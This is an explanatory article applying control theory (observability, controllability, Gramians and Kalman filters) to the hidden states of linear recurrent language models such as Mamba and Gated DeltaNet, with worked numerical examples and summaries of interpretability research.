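# Reading and steering the hidden states of linear recurrent models with control theory

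## Linear recurrent models and what their state holds

A linear recurrent model is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, one element at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, from each element to the next. In a language model, the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a recurrent layer shrinks or otherwise transforms the old state, adds a contribution from the new token, and computes an output from the updated state. The best-known family, which began with Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023), takes its equations from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems with an internal state respond to inputs.

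Most large language models are transformers, whose attention layers store an entry for every earlier token and compute a weight for each entry at every new token. Researchers can use those weights as a starting point for working out which tokens the layer drew on. But the store grows with the text, so long texts take more memory and computation. A recurrent layer holds the same number of values after ten thousand tokens as after ten, because it combines each token's contribution with the earlier ones in a fixed-size state. It keeps no per-token entries, so there is no attention map to show what it kept. A sentence on page one can affect an answer on page forty through such a layer only if some trace of it remains in the state the whole way.

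A fixed-size state can still be large. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) puts the state of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters at about 100 MB, compared with 12 MB for the first Mamba at that size. The Mamba-2 model has 48 layers with 64 heads each (a head is one of several recurrences running side by side), and each head holds a matrix of 64 by 128 numbers. That makes about 25 million numbers at four bytes each. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) cites an estimate that the states of the 2.7-billion-parameter model fill roughly 80 percent of memory when the model generates 128 texts at once.

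### The recurrence

Two lines define the layer's core:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, in the simplest case a single number, and h_t is the state, a list of N numbers. The decay A_t sets what fraction of the old state remains. The write map B_t sets which state directions the input enters, and the read map C_t sets which directions the output y_t depends on. The update is linear in the state, so for given A_t, B_t and C_t, the effects of separate inputs add up. When A_t is diagonal, each coordinate of the state evolves independently of the others. Each such coordinate is called a mode and has its own decay rate.

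A system with two modes is small enough to run by hand. In this example, the decays are 0.9 and 0.5, B = (1, 1), C = (1, 1), and the state starts at zero. The input is a 1 followed by two zeros.

| t | Input x_t | State h_t | Output y_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | (0.81, 0.25) | 1.06 |

By the third step, the slow mode has lost about a fifth of the input and the fast mode has lost three quarters. Because the two modes decay at different rates, an observer who knows that only one nonzero input arrived can use the ratio between them to work out when it arrived, and their size to work out its value.

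Without that knowledge, the same state is ambiguous. The inputs 2, −1.4, 0.45 also produce (0.81, 0.25), because the slow mode adds up to 1.62 − 1.26 + 0.45 = 0.81 and the fast one to 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.45 = 0.25. Two numbers cannot uniquely determine three arbitrary inputs, and a larger state has the same problem with longer texts.

### From constant to input-dependent coefficients

The first widely used layers of this kind kept A, B and C constant after training. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced one such model, S4. Because these matrices are constant, each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights that depend only on how long ago each input came. In the two-mode system, the weight on an input k steps back is 0.9^k + 0.5^k, which gives 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and so on. S4 applies such weights to a whole sequence at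 once, as a convolution, which makes training fast. It reached 88 percent accuracy on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,384 steps on which all earlier models had done no better than guessing.

Text turned out to be harder than audio or images. A constant system weights a filler word the same way as a name, because its weights depend only on timing. Gu and Dao isolated this weakness with selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A network with S4 layers scored 18.3 percent, while the same network with input-dependent coefficients scored 97.0 percent.

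That change, which Gu and Dao call selection, is what defines a selective state-space model. Mamba computes a positive timestep Δ_t, the write map B_t and the read map C_t from the current input, and updates the state as follows:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The A without a subscript is a list of negative numbers, fixed after training, so exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1 and the old state cannot grow on its own. A large timestep Δ_t clears the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged.

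Suppose the two-mode system's decays of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to a timestep of 1. A token with a timestep of 2 changes them to 0.81 and 0.25 and doubles the write, while a token with a timestep of 0.1 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.93 and cuts the write to a tenth. All the modes of a channel share one timestep, so their decays rise and fall together, and no token can erase the slow mode while preserving the fast one.

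The released code differs from the paper, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3*, so states recomputed from the published formula may not match those the code produces. For a mode with A = −1, the formula scales the write by 1 − exp(−Δ_t), while the code scales it by Δ_t. At a timestep of 0.1, the factors are 0.095 and 0.1, which is close enough to ignore, but at a timestep of 3 they are 0.95 and 3.

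### What happens to the old state

Later architectures kept the input-dependent coefficients and changed the transition, the matrix that multiplies the old state. Mamba's transition is diagonal, so each mode has its own decay and modes never mix inside the recurrence. In an introduction to Mamba for interpretability researchers, Danielle and Paulo describe a 370-million-parameter model in which each layer has 32,768 modes, split into 2,048 channels of 16.

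Mamba-2 has one decay per head. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, accepted this restriction because it lets the layer use the matrix-multiplication hardware of modern chips. Their algorithm ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's and allowed 128 state directions, compared with Mamba's 16. The drawback is that a shared decay can make state coordinates redundant. If both modes of the small example decay at 0.9, the states are (1, 1), (0.9, 0.9) and (0.81, 0.81), and the second coordinate always equals the first. If the write map B_t were constant, a Mamba-2 head would use only one of its 128 directions. It uses the others only because B_t changes from token to token.

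Dao and Gu also proved that a Mamba-2 layer is equivalent to a form of attention without the usual softmax normalisation, so a researcher can compute an attention-like table of how much each token contributes to each output. This reduces the contrast with transformers a little, but the table omits any information in the state that the read maps don't extract.

Positive decays can shrink a coordinate of the state but never flip its sign. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate this limitation with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A two-dimensional state can track parity by rotating half a turn at every 1 and staying still at every 0, so that its direction gives the answer. Mamba-3 adds such rotations to the decay, with angles computed from the input, and solves arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. Mamba-3 also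 writes a weighted mix of the current and previous tokens into the state, so its update contains a term in x_(t-1) that the basic recurrence lacks. A variant with a state size of 64 predicts text as well as Mamba-2 does with 128.

The DeltaNet family departs further from the diagonal form. Its state is a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values, both of them vectors; reading with a key k returns S k. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give the update of the version called Gated DeltaNet:

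S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The number α_t is an overall decay like Mamba-2's, and β_t sets how completely the new value v_t replaces the old one. The key acts as the write map. For example, suppose the state has a single row, S = (3, 5), the key is (0.6, 0.8), the new value is 7, and α and β both equal 1. Reading with the key first returns 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The update replaces 5.8 with 7 along the key, so the state becomes (3.72, 5.96) and reading with the key returns 7. Each coordinate changed by an amount that depended on the other. Since the key changes with each token, no fixed choice of coordinates makes all these transitions diagonal.

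The transition has a large effect on what the state retains. Yang and colleagues hid a pass-key in 8,000 tokens of other text and tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could retrieve it. DeltaNet, which has no decay, succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 percent and Mamba-2 30.4 percent. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, their success rates were only 22.4, 27.6 and 4.6 percent, respectively, even at 4,000 tokens. The delta rule helps a layer overwrite selectively, but the layer still cannot hold more keys without interference than the key has dimensions.

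### The layer around the recurrence

The recurrence is one part of a layer, and a model stacks dozens of layers. Every layer reads and adds to the residual stream, which carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. In Menezes and Kyrillidis's description of Mamba-2, the layer first normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the input x_t, the maps B_t and C_t, the timestep and a separate gate signal z_t. A short convolution blends x_t, B_t and C_t with their values at the preceding few tokens. The layer then applies a smooth activation function called SiLU to the results and runs the recurrence. It adds a multiple of x_t to the recurrence's output, multiplies the sum by SiLU(z_t), normalises it, projects it to the width of the residual stream and adds it to the stream.

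The convolution in the 370-million-parameter Mamba spans four positions, so the three preceding tokens can affect a layer's output without passing through its state. For anything older, the state is the layer's only memory. The output gate comes after the recurrence, so it can block information that the read map has picked up from the state. In a deep layer, the current input x_t has already been processed by the layers below, so the timestep can depend on the whole preceding text even though its formula contains only x_t. Each recurrence is linear once its coefficients are given, but the model as a whole is strongly nonlinear.

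### Models in use

Large developers mostly combine recurrent layers with some attention. Lahoti and colleagues list 2025 hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, according to Kimi's tech blog. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier Kimi Linear. K3's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, is a relative of Gated DeltaNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that it replaces the single decay α_t with a separate decay for each key dimension. K3 has three of these layers for every attention layer, according to Moonshot's release notice, *Kimi K3开放日*.

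Other developers also use the same layer in their models. 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, reports it in 34 of the 45 layers of GLM-5.3-Flash. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five open hybrid models on 30 November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and intermediate checkpoints for research. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) lists their architecture as Gated DeltaNet.

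In a hybrid model, an attention layer may still provide a fact that is missing from every recurrent state, so the states hold only part of the model's memory. The purely recurrent models analysed by Shang and colleagues and by Menezes and Kyrillidis are Mamba-2 checkpoints with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Both analyses rely on Mamba-2's single decay per head, a simplification that Kimi K3 does not use.

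### The questions control theory brings

Control theory classifies linear systems by whether and how their coefficients change. In a time-invariant system, such as S4 or the two-mode example, they are constant. In a time-varying system, they change from step to step. In a parameter-varying system, they change with a signal that an observer can measure while the system runs, and in a selective model that signal is the input. Menezes and Kyrillidis call Mamba-2 time-varying. That label fits a single recorded text, for which one can write down every A_t, B_t and C_t and treat them as given, but the coefficients are different for a different text.

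Reading or steering any of these systems raises three questions. The first is what the state retains, meaning how quickly a token's trace fades and how many past tokens the state can keep apart. The second is what an observer can recover from the outputs, such as whether 2, 1.4 and 1.06 are enough to work out both modes. The third is where inputs can drive the state, and whether some text would bring it to a chosen value. In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) single out state-space models as the architecture that opens a language model's internals to this kind of analysis. For constant coefficients, control theory answers the second and third questions exactly, using rank tests and matrices called Gramians. Most of those results assume that the input does not change the coefficients, but in Mamba it changes them at every token.

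## Observability: what later outputs reveal about the state

A linear system is observable if someone who knows its coefficients and inputs can work out its state from the outputs that follow. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea. When the coefficients are constant, finding the state means solving a set of linear equations.

If the earlier two-mode system, with decays of 0.9 and 0.5 and C = (1, 1), is in an unknown state (a, b), its current output is a + b. If the next input is zero, the next output is 0.9a + 0.5b. Outputs of 3 and 2.3 therefore give two equations in two unknowns, so the state must be (2, 1).

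Nonzero inputs make this no harder if they are known. An input of 4 at the next token would add 4 to each coordinate and so 8 to the output, making it 10.3. Subtracting the 8 gives 2.3 again. Lall's *Observability and state estimation* subtracts the inputs' contribution at the outset and then treats the system as if it had no inputs. The subtraction works because the input does not change A or C, unlike in a gated layer.

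### The rank condition and the unobservable subspace

For a state of N numbers, the observability matrix stacks the rows that turn the present state into the next N outputs:

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CA^(N−1)]

In the example, the rows of O are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5). Kalman's rank condition states that the system is observable exactly when O has rank N, meaning that no state except zero produces N zero outputs in a row. Adding more rows cannot raise the rank. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A^N is a linear combination of the lower powers of A, so every later output is a linear combination of the first N and adds no information about the state.

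If both modes instead decay by a factor of 0.9 at each step, the rows become (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The second is a multiple of the first, so the rank drops to 1. The states (2, 1) and (3, 0) both produce the outputs 3, 2.7, 2.43 and so on, so we can recover only the sum of the coordinates. The two states differ by (1, −1), and the multiples of that vector make up the unobservable subspace, the set of states whose outputs are zero at every step. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, note that A always maps this subspace into itself, so a difference that lies in it never affects the outputs, and here it shrinks by a tenth at each step.

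They also give a test that needs no powers of A. A system is unobservable exactly when A has an eigenvector v (a direction that A stretches or shrinks without turning) for which Cv = 0. If the recurrence is diagonal and all its decays differ, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, so you only need to check that the read map gives every mode a nonzero weight. Repeated decays add further eigenvectors that are easy to overlook. Gracyk (2025), in *Observability conditions for neural state-space models*, gives an example where A is the three-by-three identity matrix and C has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any nonzero state along a single coordinate axis produces a nonzero output, but the state (1, 1, −1) produces an output of zero.

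Observability can also fail when a state rotates. Dahleh and colleagues consider a particle that swings back and forth while someone records its position at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole number of half-periods, every reading equals the first or its negative, so the readings never reveal the velocity. Similarly, a Mamba-3 state tracks parity by half-turns, and if the read map took only the first coordinate, the second would never reach the output.

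### The Gramian: how well each direction shows

The rank condition gives a yes or a no, and close to the boundary the answer is of little use. The observability Gramian grades it:

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …

For a starting state h with no further input, hᵀWh is the sum of the squares of all later outputs. An eigenvector of W with a large eigenvalue has a large effect on the outputs, one with a small eigenvalue has a small effect, and one with a zero eigenvalue has no effect and is therefore unobservable.

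Lall shows that if each output carries independent noise, the least-squares estimate of the starting state has an error covariance equal to the noise variance times the inverse of W. The table applies this formula to three versions of the two-mode system, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every output and an infinitely long output record.

| Decays | Largest eigenvalue of W | Smallest eigenvalue of W | Typical error in the weakest direction |
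|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 5.98 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 and 0.89 | 10.07 | 0.0064 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 10.53 | 0 | unlimited |

The system in the middle row passes the rank test. But if its state is (2, 1), the estimate of how the total of 3 is split between the two coordinates has an error about as large as the coordinates. Recording more outputs does not help, because the starting state's effect fades and late outputs are nearly all noise.

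Rounding errors and other layers' additions to the residual stream can obscure this layer's output, much as faulty sensors would in a physical system. Rounding can also corrupt the rank test, since, as Gracyk points out, small numerical errors are enough to give a deficient matrix full rank. Gracyk therefore proposes training penalties that keep the determinant of OᵀO above a positive margin. These penalties treat A and C as constant, even for Mamba.

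### Why infer a state that anyone can read?

Engineers estimate an aircraft's state because sensors can't measure all of it. A researcher with a language model's weights can print every number in the model's state, so inferring it from outputs seems unnecessary.

Here, observability instead identifies which differences in the state can ever affect the layer's output. The rest of the model receives information about the state only through y_t. Suppose the equal-decay system stores the topic of a text in the sum of its two coordinates and the language of the text in their difference. A researcher who prints the state can read both, but later layers receive only the sum, so the language cannot affect them. Adding (1, −1) to the state would not change the layer's output, so it would not change any later layer or generated word. Steering along an unobservable direction therefore has no effect,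 and an explanation of the model's behaviour that relies on such a direction is wrong.

The engineer's question of whether outputs reveal the state still matters to people who cannot inspect the model's internals. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a whole language model as the system and its text as the output. It finds that models without a system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text) are generally observable, while models with one are not. In experiments with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, different internal trajectories produced the same text, and in some cases the provider could choose among them without the user being able to tell.

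### Probes, causal effects and stored information

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal values. In the equal-decay system, a probe with weights (1, −1) returns 1 for the state (2, 1) and 3 for (3, 0), so it decodes the language perfectly from a direction that the read map cancels out. This can happen because the researcher chose the probe's weights independently of the read map, which the model learned in training.

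This kind of temporary mismatch occurs in real models. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a transformer. After 1,000 steps, the model's last hidden vector for "The keys to the cabinet" favours the verb "is" when multiplied by the output matrix from the same step, but "are" when multiplied by the output matrix from the end of training. Linear probes could decode whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own outputs expressed it. This delay was shorter when the team trained small models with a faster learning rate for the output matrix alone. The output matrix plays the role that C plays in a recurrent layer, so the hidden vector contained the subject's number before the model's output matrix had been trained to extract it.

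Probes can also fail on information that the model does use. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, took the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba, averaged it over the 16 modes of each channel and trained a probe to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The probe put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Probes on the layer's outputs did better, with a correlation of about 0.25 with the correct labels. Wagh and Singh attribute this failure to the geometry of the state, because the averaged vectors point in almost exactly the same direction for every sentence. Yet the same vectors supported 79 percent accuracy on a sentiment test. Averaging is also a read map with equal weights, and it erases any difference that sums to zero across the modes, so the failure reveals little about what Mamba's own read maps can extract.

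A difference in the state must be observable to affect the model's final answer, but observability doesn't guarantee an effect. The observability Gramian describes only the recurrence's output y_t. The output gate can still block a perfectly observable difference, and later layers may not use what gets through. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) writes down the Gramian for Mamba, but goes too far in taking high observability to mean that the state is strongly reflected in the model's predictions.

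Measuring how part of a hidden state affects the model's answer requires intervening on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe that predicts from the hidden state of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether the model is about to answer "True" or "False". They split the model's hidden vector into thousands of features, then deleted small groups of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap was smaller: the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only features 8.5 percent, so the probe-only features had some influence.

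Image models that count objects show the opposite mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain middle-layer values between images changes the count, even though probes can decode little about the count from those values. In the final layer, probes decode the count well from values that no longer affect the answer.

Observability also differs from how much information a state holds about the text. The two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5 is fully observable, so its outputs determine the state (0.81, 0.25) exactly. But more than one input sequence leads to that state, so later outputs cannot show which one occurred.

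In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) examined whether two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters failed at recall because they stored information poorly or read it poorly. The models saw a name, then a long phonebook, and had to return that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, but for one model, marking the right entry with a single extra word more than doubled accuracy on long phonebooks. To find out why, the researchers replaced the numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on the recurrent state after the relevant entry. Marking the entry made the profession easier to decode, and decodable from earlier layers, which suggests that the problem was poor storage rather than poor reading.

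A linear probe alone cannot settle the point. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present in a form that no linear probe recovers. But the team also copied the timesteps of the number's ten or so tokens from the marked run into the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level, so the existing read maps were good enough once the writes improved.

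### Observers and the Kalman filter

Solving for the state from a batch of outputs is awkward when outputs keep arriving. An observer keeps a running estimate ĥ_t instead. It runs a copy of the system and corrects the copy whenever the predicted output differs from the real one:

ĥ_(t+1) = A ĥ_t + B x_(t+1) + L (y_t − C ĥ_t)

The gain L sets how much the difference between the actual and predicted output changes each coordinate of the state estimate. Subtracting the estimate's update equation from the true recurrence shows that the estimation error is multiplied by A − LC at every step. In an observable system, a designer can choose L to make this error shrink as fast as desired.

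For decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the gain L = (2.025, −0.625) removes the error in two steps. Suppose the true state is (2, 1), there is no further input, and the estimate starts at (0, 0). The first output, 3, moves the estimate to (6.075, −1.875), a large overshoot. The predicted output is then 4.2 but the actual output is 2.3, and correcting for the difference brings the estimate to (1.62, 0.25), which is the true state at that step. The large gain that removes the error so quickly also causes the overshoot and magnifies any noise in the outputs.

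The Kalman filter uses the gain that best balances the two. It keeps an estimate of the state and a measure of its uncertainty. At each step it predicts the next state, increases the uncertainty to allow for random disturbances, and corrects the prediction using the new output, with a larger correction when the output is more reliable. Suppose it predicts a value of 10 for a single mode, with an error variance of 4, and a measurement with noise variance 1 gives 12. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 11.6 and its variance falls to 0.8. For Gaussian noise no other filter has a smaller average squared error, and for other noise no linear filter does.

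Running a Mamba layer's recurrence gives its state exactly, so no observer is needed to estimate it. Observers still matter for studying trained models because a model can itself act as one, with hidden values that may come to estimate the state of the process that produced its data.

### Trained models as observers

Two theoretical results from 2026 give conditions under which this happens. Both assume that the data come from a dynamical system with a definite, observable state, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, and text has no agreed equivalent.

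Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, studied a linear network without recurrence. One matrix compresses the last L inputs and outputs of a linear system into a short hidden vector, and another maps that vector to predictions of the next H outputs. They proved that the hidden vector approximates the Kalman filter's estimate of the system's state, up to an invertible change of coordinates, even though the network is trained only to predict outputs. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the length of the training record.

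The Kalman estimate is very nearly a weighted sum of recent inputs and outputs, because older ones have little effect on it. Multiplying the estimate by the observability matrix gives the best prediction of future outputs, so the ideal map from past to future depends on the past only through the N numbers in the estimate. If a network learns this map through a hidden layer of N numbers, that layer has to encode the state in some coordinates.

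The theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise and inputs, a stable system, a history whose length grows with log T, and a hidden layer of exactly the right width. It also applies only to the best possible weights. The team proved that the unconstrained training problem has no bad local minima, but not that gradient descent succeeds under the theorem's limits on the weights.

In simulations, after a linear change of coordinates, the hidden values accounted for 99.9 percent of the variance in the Kalman estimates for a random four-state system. For a ten-state aircraft model, they accounted for about 98 percent, but only 82 percent for the worst coordinate. Finding the right width from the data looks harder than recovering these estimates. For the four-state system, a width of 4 gave the lowest average training loss, 0.618, but a width of 7 gave 0.621, and that difference is far smaller than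 the variation between runs.

*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) covers recurrent networks, including nonlinear ones. Its main condition is contraction, which means that two copies of the network that start in different states and receive the same observations must converge exponentially. The observed system must also be deterministic, and its state must follow from the current observation and a fixed number ℓ of that observation's time derivatives. If the network also has enough state dimensions and satisfies a rank condition much like Kalman's, its state comes to encode the system's state without loss. An ideal decoder's error is then at most a constant times κ^ℓ e^(−κt), where κ is the speed of the network's internal dynamics.

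A faster network converges sooner, but it amplifies measurement noise by a factor that grows as κ^ℓ and needs a larger decoder. A large observer gain has the same tradeoff between speed and noise. In a simulated oscillator, the error for every decoder size fell as κ increased to about 2, then rose.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The evidence on training comes from one robotics task, where networks corrected a mobile robot's estimate of its own position. A standard gated recurrent network trained with no constraint on its dynamics still turned out to be contracting, with copies that had different starting states converging in 20 trials. Mamba's decays all lie between 0 and 1, so they also pull two copies of a layer's state together when both receive the same inputs. But a token with a timestep near zero leaves the distance between the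 copies almost unchanged, so the convergence rate guaranteed for all inputs can be very slow.

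## Controllability: where inputs can drive the state

A recurrent layer gradually loses its starting state, so its inputs determine most of its later state. A linear system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. Its reachable set is the set of states that inputs can produce starting from zero. When the coefficients are constant, it is enough to study the zero start, because the state after T steps is A^T h_0 plus the inputs' contribution, where h_0 is the starting state. Steering from h_0 to a target in T steps therefore takes the same inputs as steering from zero to the target minus A^T h_0.

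### The rank test and duality

In the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5 and B = (1, 1), two inputs produce the state

h_2 = AB x_1 + B x_2 = (0.9 x_1 + x_2, 0.5 x_1 + x_2)

The vectors AB = (0.9, 0.5) and B = (1, 1) point in different directions, so the right pair of inputs reaches any state. For N state numbers, the controllability matrix collects these vectors as columns:

R = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

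The system is controllable exactly when R has rank N. As with observability, further steps add no new directions, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. If both modes decay by a factor of 0.9, the columns of R are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), so inputs reach only multiples of (1, 1).

Transposing R gives the observability matrix of a system with transition Aᵀ and read map Bᵀ. By this duality, every result about observability has a counterpart about controllability, and a direction that doesn't affect any output corresponds to a direction that no input can drive. In the two-mode example, A is diagonal and B and C have the same entries, so the observability and controllability tests give identical answers. A trained layer has separate write and read maps, so inputs can drive a direction that doesn't affect the outputs.

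Nosrati and colleagues describe sparse Mamba, a variant that fixes A and B in the controllable canonical form, a standard pattern that always passes the rank test. A change of coordinates preserves the rank of R, so it can convert only controllable models to this form, although the paper says it can convert any state-space model. The equal-decay system, for example, cannot be converted.

### What it costs to reach a state

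Some reachable states can require much larger inputs than others. Engineers measure the size of the inputs by their energy, the sum of their squares. Starting from zero, the two-mode system reaches (1, 1) in two steps with inputs 0 and 1, which have an energy of 1. Reaching (1, 0) in two steps takes inputs of 2.5 and −1.25, which have an energy of about 7.8. The first input leaves the state at (2.25, 1.25) after one step of decay, and the second cancels the fast mode and more than half of the slow one.

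To find the cheapest inputs in general, stack them in a vector u and put their effects on the final state in the columns of R_T = [A^(T−1)B, …, AB, B], so that h_T = R_T u. For a target h*, try inputs of the form u = R_Tᵀ z. They reach the target if W_T z = h*, where

W_T = R_T R_Tᵀ = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + A^(T−1)BBᵀ(A^(T−1))ᵀ

is the controllability Gramian. If W_T is invertible, this gives the minimum-energy formula:

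u = R_Tᵀ W_T⁻¹ h*, with energy h*ᵀ W_T⁻¹ h*

Any other inputs that reach h* have the form u + v, where R_T v = 0. Then uᵀv = zᵀR_T v = 0, so the energy of u + v is the energy of u plus the energy of v, and no other inputs reach h* with less energy than u.

The table gives the minimum energy for three cases.

| Target and decays | Two steps | Ten steps | No limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), decays 0.9 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
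| (1, 0), decays 0.9 and 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| (1, 0), decays 0.9 and 0.89 | 17,921 | 265 | 75 |

Reaching the state (1, 0) in two steps takes a lot of input energy because every input enters both modes equally, and only the difference in their decay rates can separate them. With more time, the lowest-energy plan uses small positive inputs, the largest about 0.2, and ends with an input of −0.13. By then the early inputs have mostly decayed in the fast mode but persist in the slow mode. Decay rates of 0.9 and 0.89 barely separate the modes, so reaching (1, 0) takes an input energy of 75 even with unlimited time.

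Moving the state a distance d along an eigenvector of the Gramian with eigenvalue λ takes at least d²/λ of input energy, so directions with smaller eigenvalues take more energy to reach. For decays of 0.9 and 0.5 and unlimited steps, the eigenvalues are 5.98 and 0.62, the same as for observability.

Limiting the size of the inputs can make a state unreachable. Suppose every input must lie between −1 and 1. With decays of 0.9 and 0.89, the gap between the two coordinates can never exceed 10 − 9.09 = 0.91, however long the sequence is. The state (1, 0) has a gap of 1, so it is unreachable even though the system passes the rank test.

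Trained layers have limits of this kind. Mamba normalises the vector from which it computes its inputs. It also applies SiLU to x_t before the recurrence, and SiLU never returns less than about −0.28. The recurrence therefore can't receive the −1.25 in the two-step plan, but it can receive the −0.13 in the long plan.

More modes make the problem worse. As Nosrati and colleagues note, Mamba's real-valued initialisation sets the entries of A to −1, −2, −3, and so on. For a channel with 16 such modes, a small constant timestep and equal constant writes, moving the state in the hardest direction takes more than 10^20 times as much input energy as in the easiest. The channel is controllable in theory because its decays all differ, but single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. A write map that changes from token to token can greatly reduce the energy needed in the hard directions.

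### What counts as an input

An engineer usually knows which quantity is the input, such as the voltage on a motor, but a language model has several candidates. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as four nested dynamical systems, which run across tokens, layers, generation steps and exchanges with the outside world. Each has its own state and possible inputs. The reachable set for the state h_t of one recurrent layer depends on which of four things someone can choose.

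| What someone chooses | States reachable after T tokens | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | A finite set | None |
| Continuous input vectors | A curved set | Only local approximations |
| The written signal x_t, with frozen gates | A linear subspace | Time-varying Gramian |
| The state itself | Every state | Length of the edit |

A model always computes the same state from the same text, so T tokens can produce no more states than there are texts of that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. The state of one Mamba-2 head holds 8,192 numbers, and their signs alone can form 2^8192 patterns, or about 10^2466. Texts shorter than about 525 tokens cannot produce all these patterns, even if every text leads to a different one. The minimum-energy formula returns real-valued inputs that may not correspond to any token, so finding a text that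 brings the state near a target requires searching over possible texts.

**Continuous input vectors.** Someone with access to the model can replace token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, with vectors of their own. The states they can reach with T vectors of d numbers each form a set of at most Td dimensions. This set is curved because the vectors also change the gates. For example, suppose the two-mode system is in state (1, 1) and the next token's timestep equals its input x, for x of zero or more. Inputs of 0, 1 and 2 then lead to (1, 1), (1.9, 1.5) and (4.81, 4.25), which do not lie on a line. If the timestep is fixed at 1, the same inputs lead to states that lie on a line: (0.9, 0.5), (1.9, 1.5) and (2.9, 2.5).

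No single Gramian describes such a set. Tamekue, Yu and Ching (2026), in *Minimum-Energy Control For Control-Affine Systems*, explain that in a general nonlinear system the Gramian has to depend on the path the state takes. They alternate between recomputing the inputs and the Gramian until both converge, and they prove that under certain conditions this gives the lowest-energy inputs within a restricted class. Their equations allow the state to enter nonlinearly but require the input to enter linearly. The theorem does not cover Mamba, where the state enters linearly but the input enters nonlinearly, through the exponential that sets the decay.

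A researcher can record the gates on one text, freeze them and change only x_t, the signal written to the state. The layer is then a time-varying linear system, and Tamekue and colleagues note that the Gramian formula still holds for such systems. Products of the recorded decays replace the powers of A, and each write uses its own B_t. The states reachable from zero form a linear subspace. A Mamba-2 head multiplies all 128 state directions by the same decay, so this subspace is the span of the write maps recorded so far. Spanning all 128 directions takes at least 128 tokens.

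The input energy needed to reach a state now depends on the recorded text, so a direction that is easy to drive on one text can be practically unreachable on another. Suppose the first token has a timestep of 1 and the second a timestep of 2, which changes the second step's decays to 0.81 and 0.25 and doubles its write. Reaching (1, 0) then takes an energy of 3.2, compared with 7.8 earlier. If the second timestep is 0.1 instead, the decays are nearly equal and the write is weak, so the energy rises to about 27,600.

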